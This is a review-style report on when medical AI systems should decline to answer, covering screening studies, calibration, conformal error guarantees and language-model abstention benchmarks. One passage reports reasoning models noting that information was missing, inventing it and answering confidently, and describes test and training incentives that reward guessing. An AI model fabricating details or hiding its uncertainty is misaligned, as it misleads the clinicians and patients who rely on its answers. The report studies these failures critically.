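*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of ways to build AI into screening. Nine were replays, which supplied almost nine in ten of the roughly one million exams. Two compared results before and after a clinic introduced AI, and only two were prospective, one of them randomized.

Five of the 13 studies used AI to sort exams by risk, the arrangement closest to selective prediction. Pooling them, Sossavi and colleagues found that cancer detection stayed the same and recalls (women called back for more tests) fell by 11%. Four of the five were replays, and each had between 8% and 22% fewer recalls than ordinary screening and found about as many cancers. In the other, a randomized trial in Sweden called MASAI, recalls rose slightly, from 2.04% to 2.15% of women, and detection rose by a fifth.

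Part of the explanation is that in the trial, at least one radiologist read every exam, and for the higher-risk exams the radiologists saw the AI's marks on the image, which may have helped them notice cancers. A replay cannot measure that help because it reuses the radiologists' original decisions. Two of the four replays used the AI only to reduce the number of exams radiologists had to read, so they could not have found more cancers than the original screening did. None of the live studies in the review let AI clear women without a radiologist reading their exams, so the support for doing that comes only from replays.

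Replays and live studies also give different results for how much work AI creates when it replaces one reader. In the one prospective study of this arrangement, also Swedish, 21% fewer exams went to a consensus discussion. In the replays, the change ranged from none to a 305% increase. Different thresholds and rules for settling disagreements probably explain much of the spread, but a clinic could not have relied on the simulated figures to plan its staffing.

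The Capital Region of Denmark offers a closer comparison because it first replayed its own exams with AI and then introduced the same brand of AI in live screening. *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues) reports the replay, which covered 114,421 women. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) reports the live results, comparing about 60,000 women screened before the AI was introduced with 58,000 screened after.

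| | Replay | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with low scores | AI clears them | One radiologist reads them |
| Exams with the highest scores | AI recalls the woman | Two radiologists read them, with AI support |
| Reading saved | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| Change in false positives | Down 25% | Down 32% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.8, compared with 6.9 without AI | 8.2, compared with 7.0 before AI |

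The region kept a radiologist on every exam instead of adopting the system it had simulated, so it saved only about half as much reading as in the replay. The higher detection rate may be partly due to timing rather than AI, because the typical gap between screenings had grown from 845 to 993 days, which gives cancers longer to develop.

Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, a presentation by the head of the program, reports that radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 exams that the AI had scored as low risk. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last exam, and the AI could not compare an exam with earlier ones. An AI working alone at the cutoff used in live screening would have cleared all 14. The replay might have cleared fewer, because it used a stricter cutoff for low risk for most of the equivalent period.

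### Weaknesses of the design

The radiologists in a replay read their cases in ordinary sessions, with many easy exams in between, and did not know that a model would later decline some of them. If a model removes 63% of the exams, the rest may be harder on average, and radiologists may read them differently. Leibig and colleagues reply that they treated the model's confident answers as fully automatic to avoid guessing how people would react to them. They also say that cancer was about as common among the referred exams as among all exams, so the mix would be familiar to radiologists in that respect.

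The product that Leibig and colleagues intend is less automatic than their simulation. The radiologist would get a pre-filled normal report for an exam that the model cleared, and a warning after calling an exam normal that the model had flagged as suspicious. This decision-referral system has since gone into use in Germany, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Leibig and colleagues argue that a radiologist who corrects the model's mistakes can only improve on the simulated results. But a radiologist can also dismiss a correct warning, and they accept that only a prospective study can show how often this happens. Dvijotham and colleagues likewise assume that clinicians and AI read each case independently, and call for prospective studies.

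Sometimes a replay needs a human decision that was never made. When AI replaces one of the two readers, it disagrees with the remaining reader on some exams that never went to arbitration because the two humans had agreed. Several replays use the second reader's original decision in place of the missing one. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work by Marinovich and others, which found that simulated arbitration underestimates the number of both cancers found and women recalled.

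Nobody followed up the exams that only the AI found suspicious. If two radiologists passed an exam in 2015, the woman had no biopsy, so a cancer that the AI spotted in that exam in 2022 may appear in the records as a false positive. Leibig and colleagues reduced this risk by counting an exam as normal only if a later screening was also clear. But they left out cancers that screening had missed, including *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The replay therefore could not show whether the AI would have found those cancers or missed them too.

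The choice of which cancers to count has a large effect on measured sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues tested an AI system on 115,973 older NHS exams. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found by screening, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers that came to light over the next 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity on that broader count was 43.7%.

Including the missed cancers creates the opposite risk of giving the AI too much credit, because its flag helps a woman only if follow-up tests find the cancer. In the NHS data, the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) replayed Swiss exams and assumed that every cancer the AI flagged would be found. Yet of the 15 women in their data with an interval cancer, five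 had already been recalled for further tests at the original screening, evidently without a diagnosis.

Thresholds can also work less well in a new population than in the one used to set them. Leibig and colleagues tested their thresholds at two new sites, where the gain in sensitivity fell from 4.0 points to 2.6. Those sites belonged to the same national program, though, and the test covered only three makes of mammography machine. Dvijotham and colleagues recommend adjusting CoDoC with local cases, and showed that this worked when they used a diagnostic model on a US population it had not been trained on.

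Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such adjustment is essential. In the Swiss data, the best threshold on the AI's 100-point scale was 16 for one machine, 30 for another and 37 for the third. A single threshold of 23 would have missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machine but only 2 of 62 on the Siemens machine. A system that automatically clears low scores could do serious harm on a machine that produces low scores for everyone. Thresholds may also need to change over time. Kelly and colleagues set theirs mainly with exams from around 2016. When they ran the AI in London in 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to change the thresholds after about two weeks.

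Companies that make the systems were involved in several of these studies. Vara, the Berlin company behind the German system, paid for the replay by Leibig and colleagues, employed some of its authors and took part in the analysis. According to the paper, the authors from outside the company controlled the data and made the final decision to publish. Google funded the CoDoC study and employed most of its authors. They released their code and said they would release the scores, clinicians' decisions and diagnoses needed to reproduce the results. They also reported the two tuberculosis systems on which their method failed. According to Vejborg, the team behind the Danish replay included a founder of the AI it was testing.

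## Whether systems decline the right cases

The safety argument starts from the claim that a model's errors are concentrated in the cases it declines. In the German mammography replay, the AI did better than the radiologists on the exams it was confident about, which suggests that its confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. Results from intensive care are much less encouraging.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

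Lechuga Lopez and colleagues trained and tested five models on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, the models estimated the probability of each of 25 conditions, including high blood pressure and stroke. One model used only measurements recorded over time, another used only chest X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two.

The main score was AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers then made each model decline the patients it was least certain about, recalculated the score for the rest, and averaged the results over the whole range of thresholds. On average across the conditions, this selective score was lower than the ordinary one for all five models, whereas it would have been higher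 if confidence were a good guide. MedFuse had the best ordinary score, 0.739, and its selective score was 0.705.

| Condition (MedFuse) | Share of training patients who had it | Score on all patients | Selective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Coronary heart disease | 31% | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| Shock | 18% | 0.820 | 0.748 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
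| Stroke and related conditions | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |

Whether declining helped depended mostly on how common the condition was. Declining improved MedFuse's score for all nine conditions that more than 23% of patients had, and worsened it for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The exception was conduction disorders of the heart, where the score barely changed. The model recognized these well from the X-ray alone, perhaps because many of the patients had a visible pacemaker.

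Lechuga Lopez and colleagues blame poor calibration. Averaged over the conditions, MedFuse's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points for all patients together, but by 49 points among patients who had the condition in question and 9 points among those who didn't. The larger the gap among patients with the condition, the worse selective prediction did, for DrFuse and MeTra as well as MedFuse.

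But some of that gap would appear even in a model that was perfectly calibrated overall. About 7% of patients had gastrointestinal bleeding, and MedFuse's gaps for this condition were 90 points among patients who were bleeding and 7 points among the rest. A model that gave every patient a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall, yet its gaps would be 93 and 7 points. A large gap among sick patients may therefore mean only that the model can't recognize a rare condition.

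The selective score can also fall without any miscalibration. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke, and that a model answers only when it is at least 80% sure. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model's estimated risk of stroke | Patients | Actual strokes | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 850 | 17 | answers "no stroke" |
| 40% | 130 | 52 | declines |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | declines |

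This model is perfectly calibrated. Its selective risk is 2%, compared with 7.8% if it answered for every patient, and declining avoids 61 of the 78 errors it would otherwise make. Yet its AUROC falls from 0.85 on all patients to 0.5 on the answered ones, because it gives every answered patient the same predicted risk. A falling AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a system declines the wrong cases.

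The example does show why rare conditions need separate attention. When few patients have a condition, a model's high-confidence answers are nearly always that the condition is absent. The model answers for 17 stroke patients and gets all of them wrong, yet its error rate is very low. A hospital would want to know how many sick patients are among the answered cases, and neither AUROC nor the error rate shows that.

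To address this, Lechuga Lopez and colleagues gave more weight in training to mistakes about patients with rarer conditions. They describe the gains in selective prediction as small and rarely statistically significant. MedFuse's gain looks larger on average, as its selective score rose from 0.705 to 0.764, above its ordinary score of 0.742. But its overall calibration gap also grew, from 2 to 5 points, because its risk estimates for healthy patients became less accurate. All the data came from one hospital, so the results may differ elsewhere.

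Changing how a model expresses its answer may also help. Many general-purpose medical models write a diagnosis as text, so the probabilities they compute are for the next piece of text, not the diagnosis. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) instead trained a model to give a probability for each possible answer. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those of a text-writing model with the same underlying network, but its probabilities matched its actual accuracy far better than the other model's did. The next section covers further problems that text-writing models have with abstaining.

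### Accuracy gaps between groups

Average accuracy can hide a system's results for particular groups, such as patients with a rare condition. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that declining uncertain cases in five image and text datasets raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the answered cases fell. The problem was worst where a model had learned a shortcut that worked for most cases but failed on the others.

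This could happen with collapsed lungs, for example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so a model may learn to look for the drain instead of the collapse. It will then be confidently wrong about untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Suppose the shortcut works for 900 patients (group A) and misleads the model about 100 others (group B). Suppose also that doctors are right in 90% of the cases they decide, whichever group the patients are in.

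| | Group A (900 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right if it answers for everyone | 810 (90%) | 45 (45%) |
| Cases the model declines | 180 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Model right on the cases it answers | 700 of 720 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Right after doctors decide the declined cases | 862 (96%) | 56 (56%) |

When the model declines low-confidence cases, its accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 85.5% to 92.3% across both groups but drops from 45% to 33% in group B. The model makes most of its errors in group B with high confidence, because the missing drain is a strong signal, and most of its correct answers with low confidence. A confidence threshold therefore removes more correct answers than errors there.

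Whether this makes group B worse off depends on what the system replaces. If the model used to decide every case, abstention raises accuracy in group B from 45% to 56%, because doctors now see 40 of its patients. If doctors used to decide every case, accuracy in group B falls from 90% to 56%, while group A improves. Selective automation in hospitals usually takes over cases that doctors used to decide.

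Jones and colleagues also proved that if a model's confidence levels follow a certain regular pattern, declining to answer raises its accuracy on groups it gets right more than half the time and lowers it on groups it gets right less often. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group, abstaining improved accuracy on all of the groups.

More recent medical data contain such gaps too. A single threshold for the Swiss mammograms that Blum and colleagues replayed would have made a woman's risk of a missed cancer depend heavily on the make of her clinic's machine. In the intensive-care data, patients who had the condition were the disadvantaged group. Hospitals can check for both problems by counting errors separately for each machine and disease. They should also count errors by sex and ethnicity, where discrimination law may apply too.

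### Methods that promise a cap on errors

Some methods go further than a confidence threshold and guarantee a limit on errors. Most use *conformal prediction*, which compares a model's scores with cases whose answers are known. It gives each new patient a set of possible diagnoses, making the sets just large enough to contain the right diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. If only two diagnoses are possible and the set contains both, the model has in effect abstained. TRUECAM, which tells two types of lung cancer apart on tissue slides, works this way. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports that TRUECAM met its targets on two datasets.

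A guarantee of this kind applies to all patients together, not to each type of answer. A set that contains both possible diagnoses can't be wrong, so if half the patients get such a set, all the errors fall on the other half. An overall error rate of 10% then means that a fifth of that half get a wrong answer. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, models that used only cough recordings had a 90% target, but they were right just 74% to 78% of the time when they gave a single answer. A doctor who thought the 90% guarantee applied to those single answers would have trusted them too much.

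#### How StratCP works

StratCP, which Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes, gives separate guarantees for the patients a model answers and the patients it defers. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of the selected predictions that are expected to be wrong. A hospital could add it to an existing model without retraining. With a 5% limit, it works roughly as follows:

1. The hospital collects calibration cases, for which experts have established the right diagnosis.
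2. For each diagnosis that doctors might act on, StratCP compares the new patients' scores with those of the calibration cases.
3. It selects as many new patients as it can while keeping the expected share of wrong predictions among them at or below 5%. Doctors can act on these predictions at once.
4. It applies the same selection rule to the calibration cases, and keeps only those that it would have deferred.
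5. It uses these harder cases to work out how large a set of diagnoses must be to include the right one 95% of the time. Each deferred patient gets a set of this kind, which can guide further tests or an expert's review.

The selection in steps 2 and 3 uses an existing method called conformal selection, which *SafeImpute* (2026) applies to gaps in medical records. Suppose there are 999 calibration patients and 200 new ones, and four calibration patients scored at least 0.9 for a type of tumor they did not have. The method adds one to that count to be safe, which gives about five false alarms per 1,000 patients, or one among the 200 new ones. If 20 new patients score at least 0.9, about one of those predictions should be wrong, which just meets the 5% limit. If only ten do, the expected error is 10%, so the cutoff must be stricter.

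Step 4 matters because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average. Suppose StratCP selects 60% of patients, and sets calibrated on all patients contain the right diagnosis for 99% of those selected. The sets could then contain the right diagnosis for only 89% of deferred patients and still average 95% overall.

StratCP can also account for which diagnoses are related. A model might assign similar probabilities to two neighboring stages of diabetic eye disease and an unrelated condition. StratCP can list the neighboring stages first, which is more useful to a doctor planning the next step, and then adjust the size of the set so that the guarantee still holds.

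#### StratCP's results

Zitnik Lab tested StratCP on eye images and slides of brain tumors. Across 39 eye conditions, it selected an average of 119 patients with an error rate of 4.8%, while standard conformal prediction selected 98 with an error rate of 4.0%. In a test of predicting a gene mutation that helps classify brain tumors, 4.6% of the patients StratCP selected as having the mutation did not have it. For standard conformal prediction, the figure was 9.6%, nearly twice the error limit. In another test, which selected brain tumor patients likely to survive at least 18 months, StratCP's selections were right 95.4% of the time, compared with 77.7% for accepting the model's most likely answer.

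A related paper, also called *Act or Defer*, tested StratCP on predictions from health records, including new diagnoses of pancreatic cancer. StratCP kept errors within the limit for each class of prediction, and the gains were largest for rarer and more serious classes. This is encouraging after the intensive-care results, because easy answers on a common disease can't offset errors on a rare one when each diagnosis has its own limit.

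In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik project that diagnosing some brain tumors from ordinary slides alone would save about $1,650 and 8.7 days of laboratory time per case. They list trials with new patients as future work.

The limit also applies only to the average error rate over many uses, so a particular batch of patients can have more errors. And it can be meaningless when the system clears people of a rare disease. If 0.6% of women at a screening have cancer, a system that cleared all of them would miss every cancer but be wrong only 0.6% of the time, far below a 5% limit. A screening program would need a much lower limit, or a separate one on the share of cancers missed.

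The method may also select almost nobody at a small hospital. With 99 calibration patients, the lowest false-alarm rate it can establish is 1%, because it adds one to the count. At that rate, two false alarms are expected among 200 new patients, so the method can select patients only if at least 40 qualify, which keeps expected false alarms to at most 5% of those selected.

### When the hospital or scanner changes

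These guarantees require the calibration cases and the new cases to be *exchangeable*. Both must come from the same mix of patients, equipment and procedures, so that nobody could tell from the data which cases came first. *ACS* (2025), which extends conformal selection, notes that the guarantee then holds for any model, good or bad. If the cases are not exchangeable, the calculation still produces a cutoff and a stated error rate, but the actual error rate may be higher.

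Exchangeability can easily fail in medicine. In its account of TRUECAM, the Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center notes that hospitals collect and stain tissue differently, which can lead a model to make confident mistakes. A new scanner, new referring doctors or a change in who comes for screening could have the same effect.

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested a model that traces blood vessels in eye images, using three public datasets from three cameras and three populations. The researchers used data from one site to set the model to miss no more than 15% of the vessel area on average. At a harder site it missed 27%, while the system still reported the 15% limit. Nobody could have noticed the failure without images on which experts had marked the vessels.

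The researchers proved that the usual ways of rescaling a model's probabilities would not change its errors, because they don't change which parts of an image it ranks as most likely to be vessel. Giving more weight to calibration images that resembled the new site's didn't work either, since the sites had almost nothing in common. But as few as six expert-marked images from a new site restored a valid limit. A check that used only unmarked images could also warn that a site was too different. Some systems in daily use take a similar precaution with individual patients, including one for sepsis that flags unfamiliar cases.

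*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* found the same weakness in skin-lesion triage as in tracing blood vessels, which isn't diagnosis. Researchers set a system's thresholds on one collection of images and then tested the system on another, from a different kind of device.

| | Original images | Images from the other device |
|---|---|---|
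| Share of cases the system answered | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Sets that contained the right diagnosis (target 90%) | 90.4% | 84.2% |

The system answered only about a third as many cases as before, but its error rate on those cases rose from 2.1% to 7.0%. A hospital can treat a rise in abstentions as a sign that something has changed, but the extra abstentions don't make the remaining answers as safe as before.

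Zitnik Lab rightly asks for calibration cases from the place where StratCP will be used. Its summary of the results reports no test in which the method was calibrated at one hospital and used at another. A hospital also has to repeat the calibration when its equipment or patient population changes, and each time someone must establish the right diagnosis for enough new cases.

### Too little data and changed circumstances

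Confidence thresholds work better for some kinds of uncertainty than for others. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data, such as a rare diagnosis with few past examples, from uncertainty caused by changed circumstances. A model can often detect a shortage of data because the new case resembles few of its past ones, but a change is harder to detect. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of patients with a fever and a cough, and diagnoses them accurately. If a new virus starts to cause the same symptoms, the new cases will still resemble thousands of past ones, so the model can remain just as confident while being wrong much more often.

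According to the theorem, raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases as long as no range of confidence scores has higher accuracy than all the cases above it combined. The ten patients at the start of this report break that condition. Raising their threshold from 80% to 90% removes two correct answers and keeps the error on patient 5, so selective risk rises from 14% to 20%. With ten patients, that increase could easily be chance, but the same pattern in thousands of cases would be a warning. A hospital can check its own records for this pattern before using a threshold.

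Doku's clearest test of the two kinds of uncertainty used a model that predicted people's film ratings. Its confidence depended on how many ratings it had already seen. For users it had no data on, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the model declined up to a quarter of its predictions, starting with the least certain. When the model predicted later ratings from earlier ones, declining a tenth of the predictions helped slightly, but declining a quarter raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. The model could be confident about people whose tastes had changed simply because it had seen many of their old ratings.

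Resetting the thresholds with more recent ratings didn't help, because the number of past ratings doesn't show whose tastes have changed. Doku got better results with a different measure of confidence, training five versions of the model and declining the cases on which they disagreed most. This reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with only one small reversal along the way. The problem was therefore largely in what the confidence level measured, and a hospital that expects change could choose a better measure. But five versions trained on the same outdated cases can still agree on a wrong answer.

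In the medical test, a model sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 types of care for insurance approval. Its accuracy was 35% on all stays, 86% on the 8% it was most confident about, and 99% on the top 0.9%. Accuracy rose at every step, as the theorem requires. Doku concludes that the uncertainty in these records came mainly from too little data, but the argument is circular because its main evidence is that the threshold worked. The study didn't test how well the threshold would work if medical practice changed.

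These stays came from the same Boston hospital as the intensive-care data, on which selective prediction did badly for rare conditions. The two results are compatible because Doku measured accuracy over all types of care together, so a failure confined to a rare type would hardly have affected the overall figure.

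## Tests of language models on medical questions they should decline

A model that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" gives each label a probability, so a hospital can set a threshold below which the model declines to answer. Language models such as ChatGPT write their answers as text and have no fixed list of labels. The same model might write "heart attack" one time and "myocardial infarction" another. Its probability for a single diagnosis is therefore spread over many wordings, and a low probability for one wording doesn't mean that the diagnosis is doubtful. Replies can also fall between answering and declining, for example when a model names a dose and adds that the patient should check with a doctor.

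Researchers have to decide what counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counted any reply that avoids a definite answer, including one that asks for a missing detail or points out a false assumption. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, and a good reply would ask what the dog weighs. A second language model sorted the replies into answers and abstentions, and its decisions matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

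Measuring confidence is harder too. A user can ask a language model for the probability that its answer is right, but the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may be badly calibrated. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, studied a model that reads medical reports, including spinal MRI reports. They averaged the model's stated probability with one that a small classifier computed from the model's internal activity, and they write that this improved the choice of which reports to hand to a person. Hospitals can do this only with models whose internal activity they can see, which rules out most commercial ones.

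### The incentive to guess

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess among five options therefore scores 0.2 points on average, more than declining does. Developers who pick the version of a model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If the test deducts four points, the model must be more than 80% likely to be right, the threshold in the example of the ten patients. The same incentive to guess applies to legal questions, where a guess can be an invented case.

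Training can also reward guessing directly. In a common late stage of training, developers reward a model whenever its answer matches a known correct one. Kirichenko and colleagues followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training and found that this stage made it worse at abstaining. They also found that two models trained further to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the original models. The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made them worse at abstaining.

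Developers can change the rewards used in training. TruthRL, the method Zhang and colleagues studied, scores an abstention below a right answer and above a wrong one. *DoC* applies a similar idea to diagnosis during a conversation. The training records give the final diagnosis but not when it became clear. *DoC* therefore looks for the earliest point in each conversation from which a model keeps naming the right diagnosis, and trains the new model to output "defer" before that point. A second round of training rewards a correct first diagnosis, penalizes a wrong one more than giving no diagnosis at all, and also penalizes delay.

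The first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time on 60 transcripts of simulated emergency calls, but only 51.2% of the time on conversations from medical history-taking exams. Sensible rewards evidently don't guarantee that the model waits long enough before giving a diagnosis.

### Questions with missing information

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. On its medical dataset, MediQ, models almost never abstained when they should have. Across all the datasets, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, although a carefully written instruction helped. But the models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old.

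Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a purely medical test called MedAbstain. They took multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, and put each one to the models in four forms:

- the original question
- the original question with an added option to abstain
- the question without some of the details needed to answer it
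- the incomplete question with an added option to abstain

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose the details to remove. The researchers measured uncertainty by using conformal prediction to find how many options a set had to contain to include the right answer 90% of the time.

Offering the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing details from the question did. Part of that increase may be an artifact, because the set has one more option to include. The finding is still worrying, because a missing test result ought to affect uncertainty more than the question's format does. Models abstained most when a question was incomplete and included the option to abstain, so a hospital that wants models to abstain should at least offer that option explicitly.

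Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on. Larger models were not consistently better, and some very accurate ones often failed to abstain. GPT-4.1 departed from the general pattern in some settings, where the added option increased both its uncertainty and its accuracy. The study left out OpenAI's reasoning models because they don't provide the probabilities it needed.

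Human annotators then checked a sample of the incomplete questions. They judged that abstaining was the right response to 77.55% of them. The model had abstained on only 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions:

| Annotators' judgment | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Should abstain | 5 | 33 |
| Should answer | 2 | 9 |

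Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but random abstentions would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the model's own. The model answered nearly every question, and its seven abstentions are too few to make this difference meaningful, but they give no sign that it picked the right questions to decline. Yang and Wu cite another medical test, MedQAbstain, in which models also often answered when they could have abstained.

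### Answering, asking or handing over

Yang and Wu tested three newer models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. They showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the records of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much was missing. In each situation, a model could answer, ask for one more item or hand over the case. If it asked for an item, it then had to answer or hand over the case.

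The three models behaved very differently, with at least two choosing different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the record. GPT also diagnosed more often as the record filled up, but handed over more patients than Gemini. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the record, and in 50% when it had the full record and there was nothing left to ask for. Two clinics could therefore give the same instructions to different models and get very different workloads. The settings may explain some of this, since GPT ran with its reasoning switched off and the others used their defaults.

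Qwen was more likely to give a diagnosis when it chose which additional item of information to see, but it was not clearly more accurate. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after choosing the item itself and 57% of the time after receiving a random item from the same record. Of these diagnoses, 65% were right after its own choice and 67% after the random item. The two items differed in 81 situations. Qwen's choice led to a better outcome in 16 of these and a worse one in 16, counting a handover as better than a wrong diagnosis but worse than a right one.

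Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain. Their reported differences imply these totals:

| Qwen's result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the option to ask, Qwen gave 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, so its accuracy when it answered fell from 77% to 72%. Of the 32 situations in which it had originally been wrong, 14 now ended in a handover or a right diagnosis, but the totals imply that only one was a right diagnosis. When Qwen had the whole record, its wrong diagnoses fell by 14 percentage points. But in half of those cases it asked for information that didn't exist. The study counted these requests as neither a diagnosis nor a handover, and in a clinic they would leave the patient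 waiting until someone noticed.

Asking may work better when a model can put its own questions to a real patient, or ask more than one question. The records also didn't include a judgment of when a clinician should take over, so the study can't show which model handed over the right patients.

### Penalties for confident mistakes

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests models on difficult scans. Its first version had 50 cases and measured only accuracy. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists got 83% of the cases right and trainees 45%. GPT-5 had scored 30%. In November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its ordinary website and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning.

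RadLE 2.0, which the lab released in July 2026, has 200 cases. For each case, the model gives a diagnosis with a confidence level from 0 to 4, or replies "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

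A score near 1,000 can come from different behavior. A reader who answers all 200 cases with full confidence, getting 150 right and 50 wrong, scores 1,000 points. So does a reader who answers 100 cases correctly with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the other 100. A hospital with a good fallback would prefer the second reader because that reader makes no mistakes.

The best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the gap in points probably comes from confident mistakes. The lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more. Open-weight models and models built for medicine were the worst at abstaining. They answered nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence, so medical training evidently doesn't make a model better at declining.

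The lab also calculates a handover score, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on this score, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy and Claude Fable 5 the most points. A high handover score doesn't show that radiologists would get the declined cases right.

RadLE's penalty is also mild by medical standards. A confident wrong answer loses only as many points as a confident right answer gains, so a model that did well on RadLE might still answer too readily for a hospital that wants answers only when the model is at least 80% confident.

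A test of later models has less even penalties. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* ranks 20 models on 900 synthetic patients, 640 of whom have a serious condition. The model reads a summary of what the patient told a general practitioner and decides whether the patient needs prompt attention. It loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious case for the wrong serious reason. The final score is 100 for perfect answers and 0 for escalating every patient as a suspected heart attack. By the same formula, sending everyone to routine care would score about −300.

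Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. The leading models missed fewer than 10% of serious cases and escalated between 20% and 40% of harmless ones. This balance is far more cautious than in MedAbstain, but the tasks differ and the models here were asked specifically about escalation. Such caution would also send many healthy people for urgent care. If 95 of 100 patients at a clinic had nothing serious and the model escalated 30% of those, about 28 of its roughly 33 urgent referrals would be unnecessary.

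Cortico makes clinical software, and three of the leading models helped write the scoring rules or the medical reference behind them. The scoring has already needed a major correction. A literature review judged about two-thirds of the answers that an earlier version penalized to be safe. People evidently disagree about which patients a model should pass on, which limits how precisely any such test can rank models.

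### When the doctor is less accurate than the AI

RadLE's radiologists outscored every model, so they would be a strong fallback. By contrast, in Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system, published in *Science* in October 2026, the system outscored generalist physicians. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes MAI-DxO as imitating a panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. It starts with the patient's main complaint, asks questions, orders tests and names a diagnosis. The cases were simulations based on real patients.

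IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and physicians 36.1%, even though the physicians could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%.

These physicians could still be useful as a fallback, depending on how accurate they are on the cases the AI declines. At the published rates, the AI would be wrong on about 51 of the 304 hard cases, and a physician would be right on about 110. Those 110 might include all of the AI's 51 errors or none of them.

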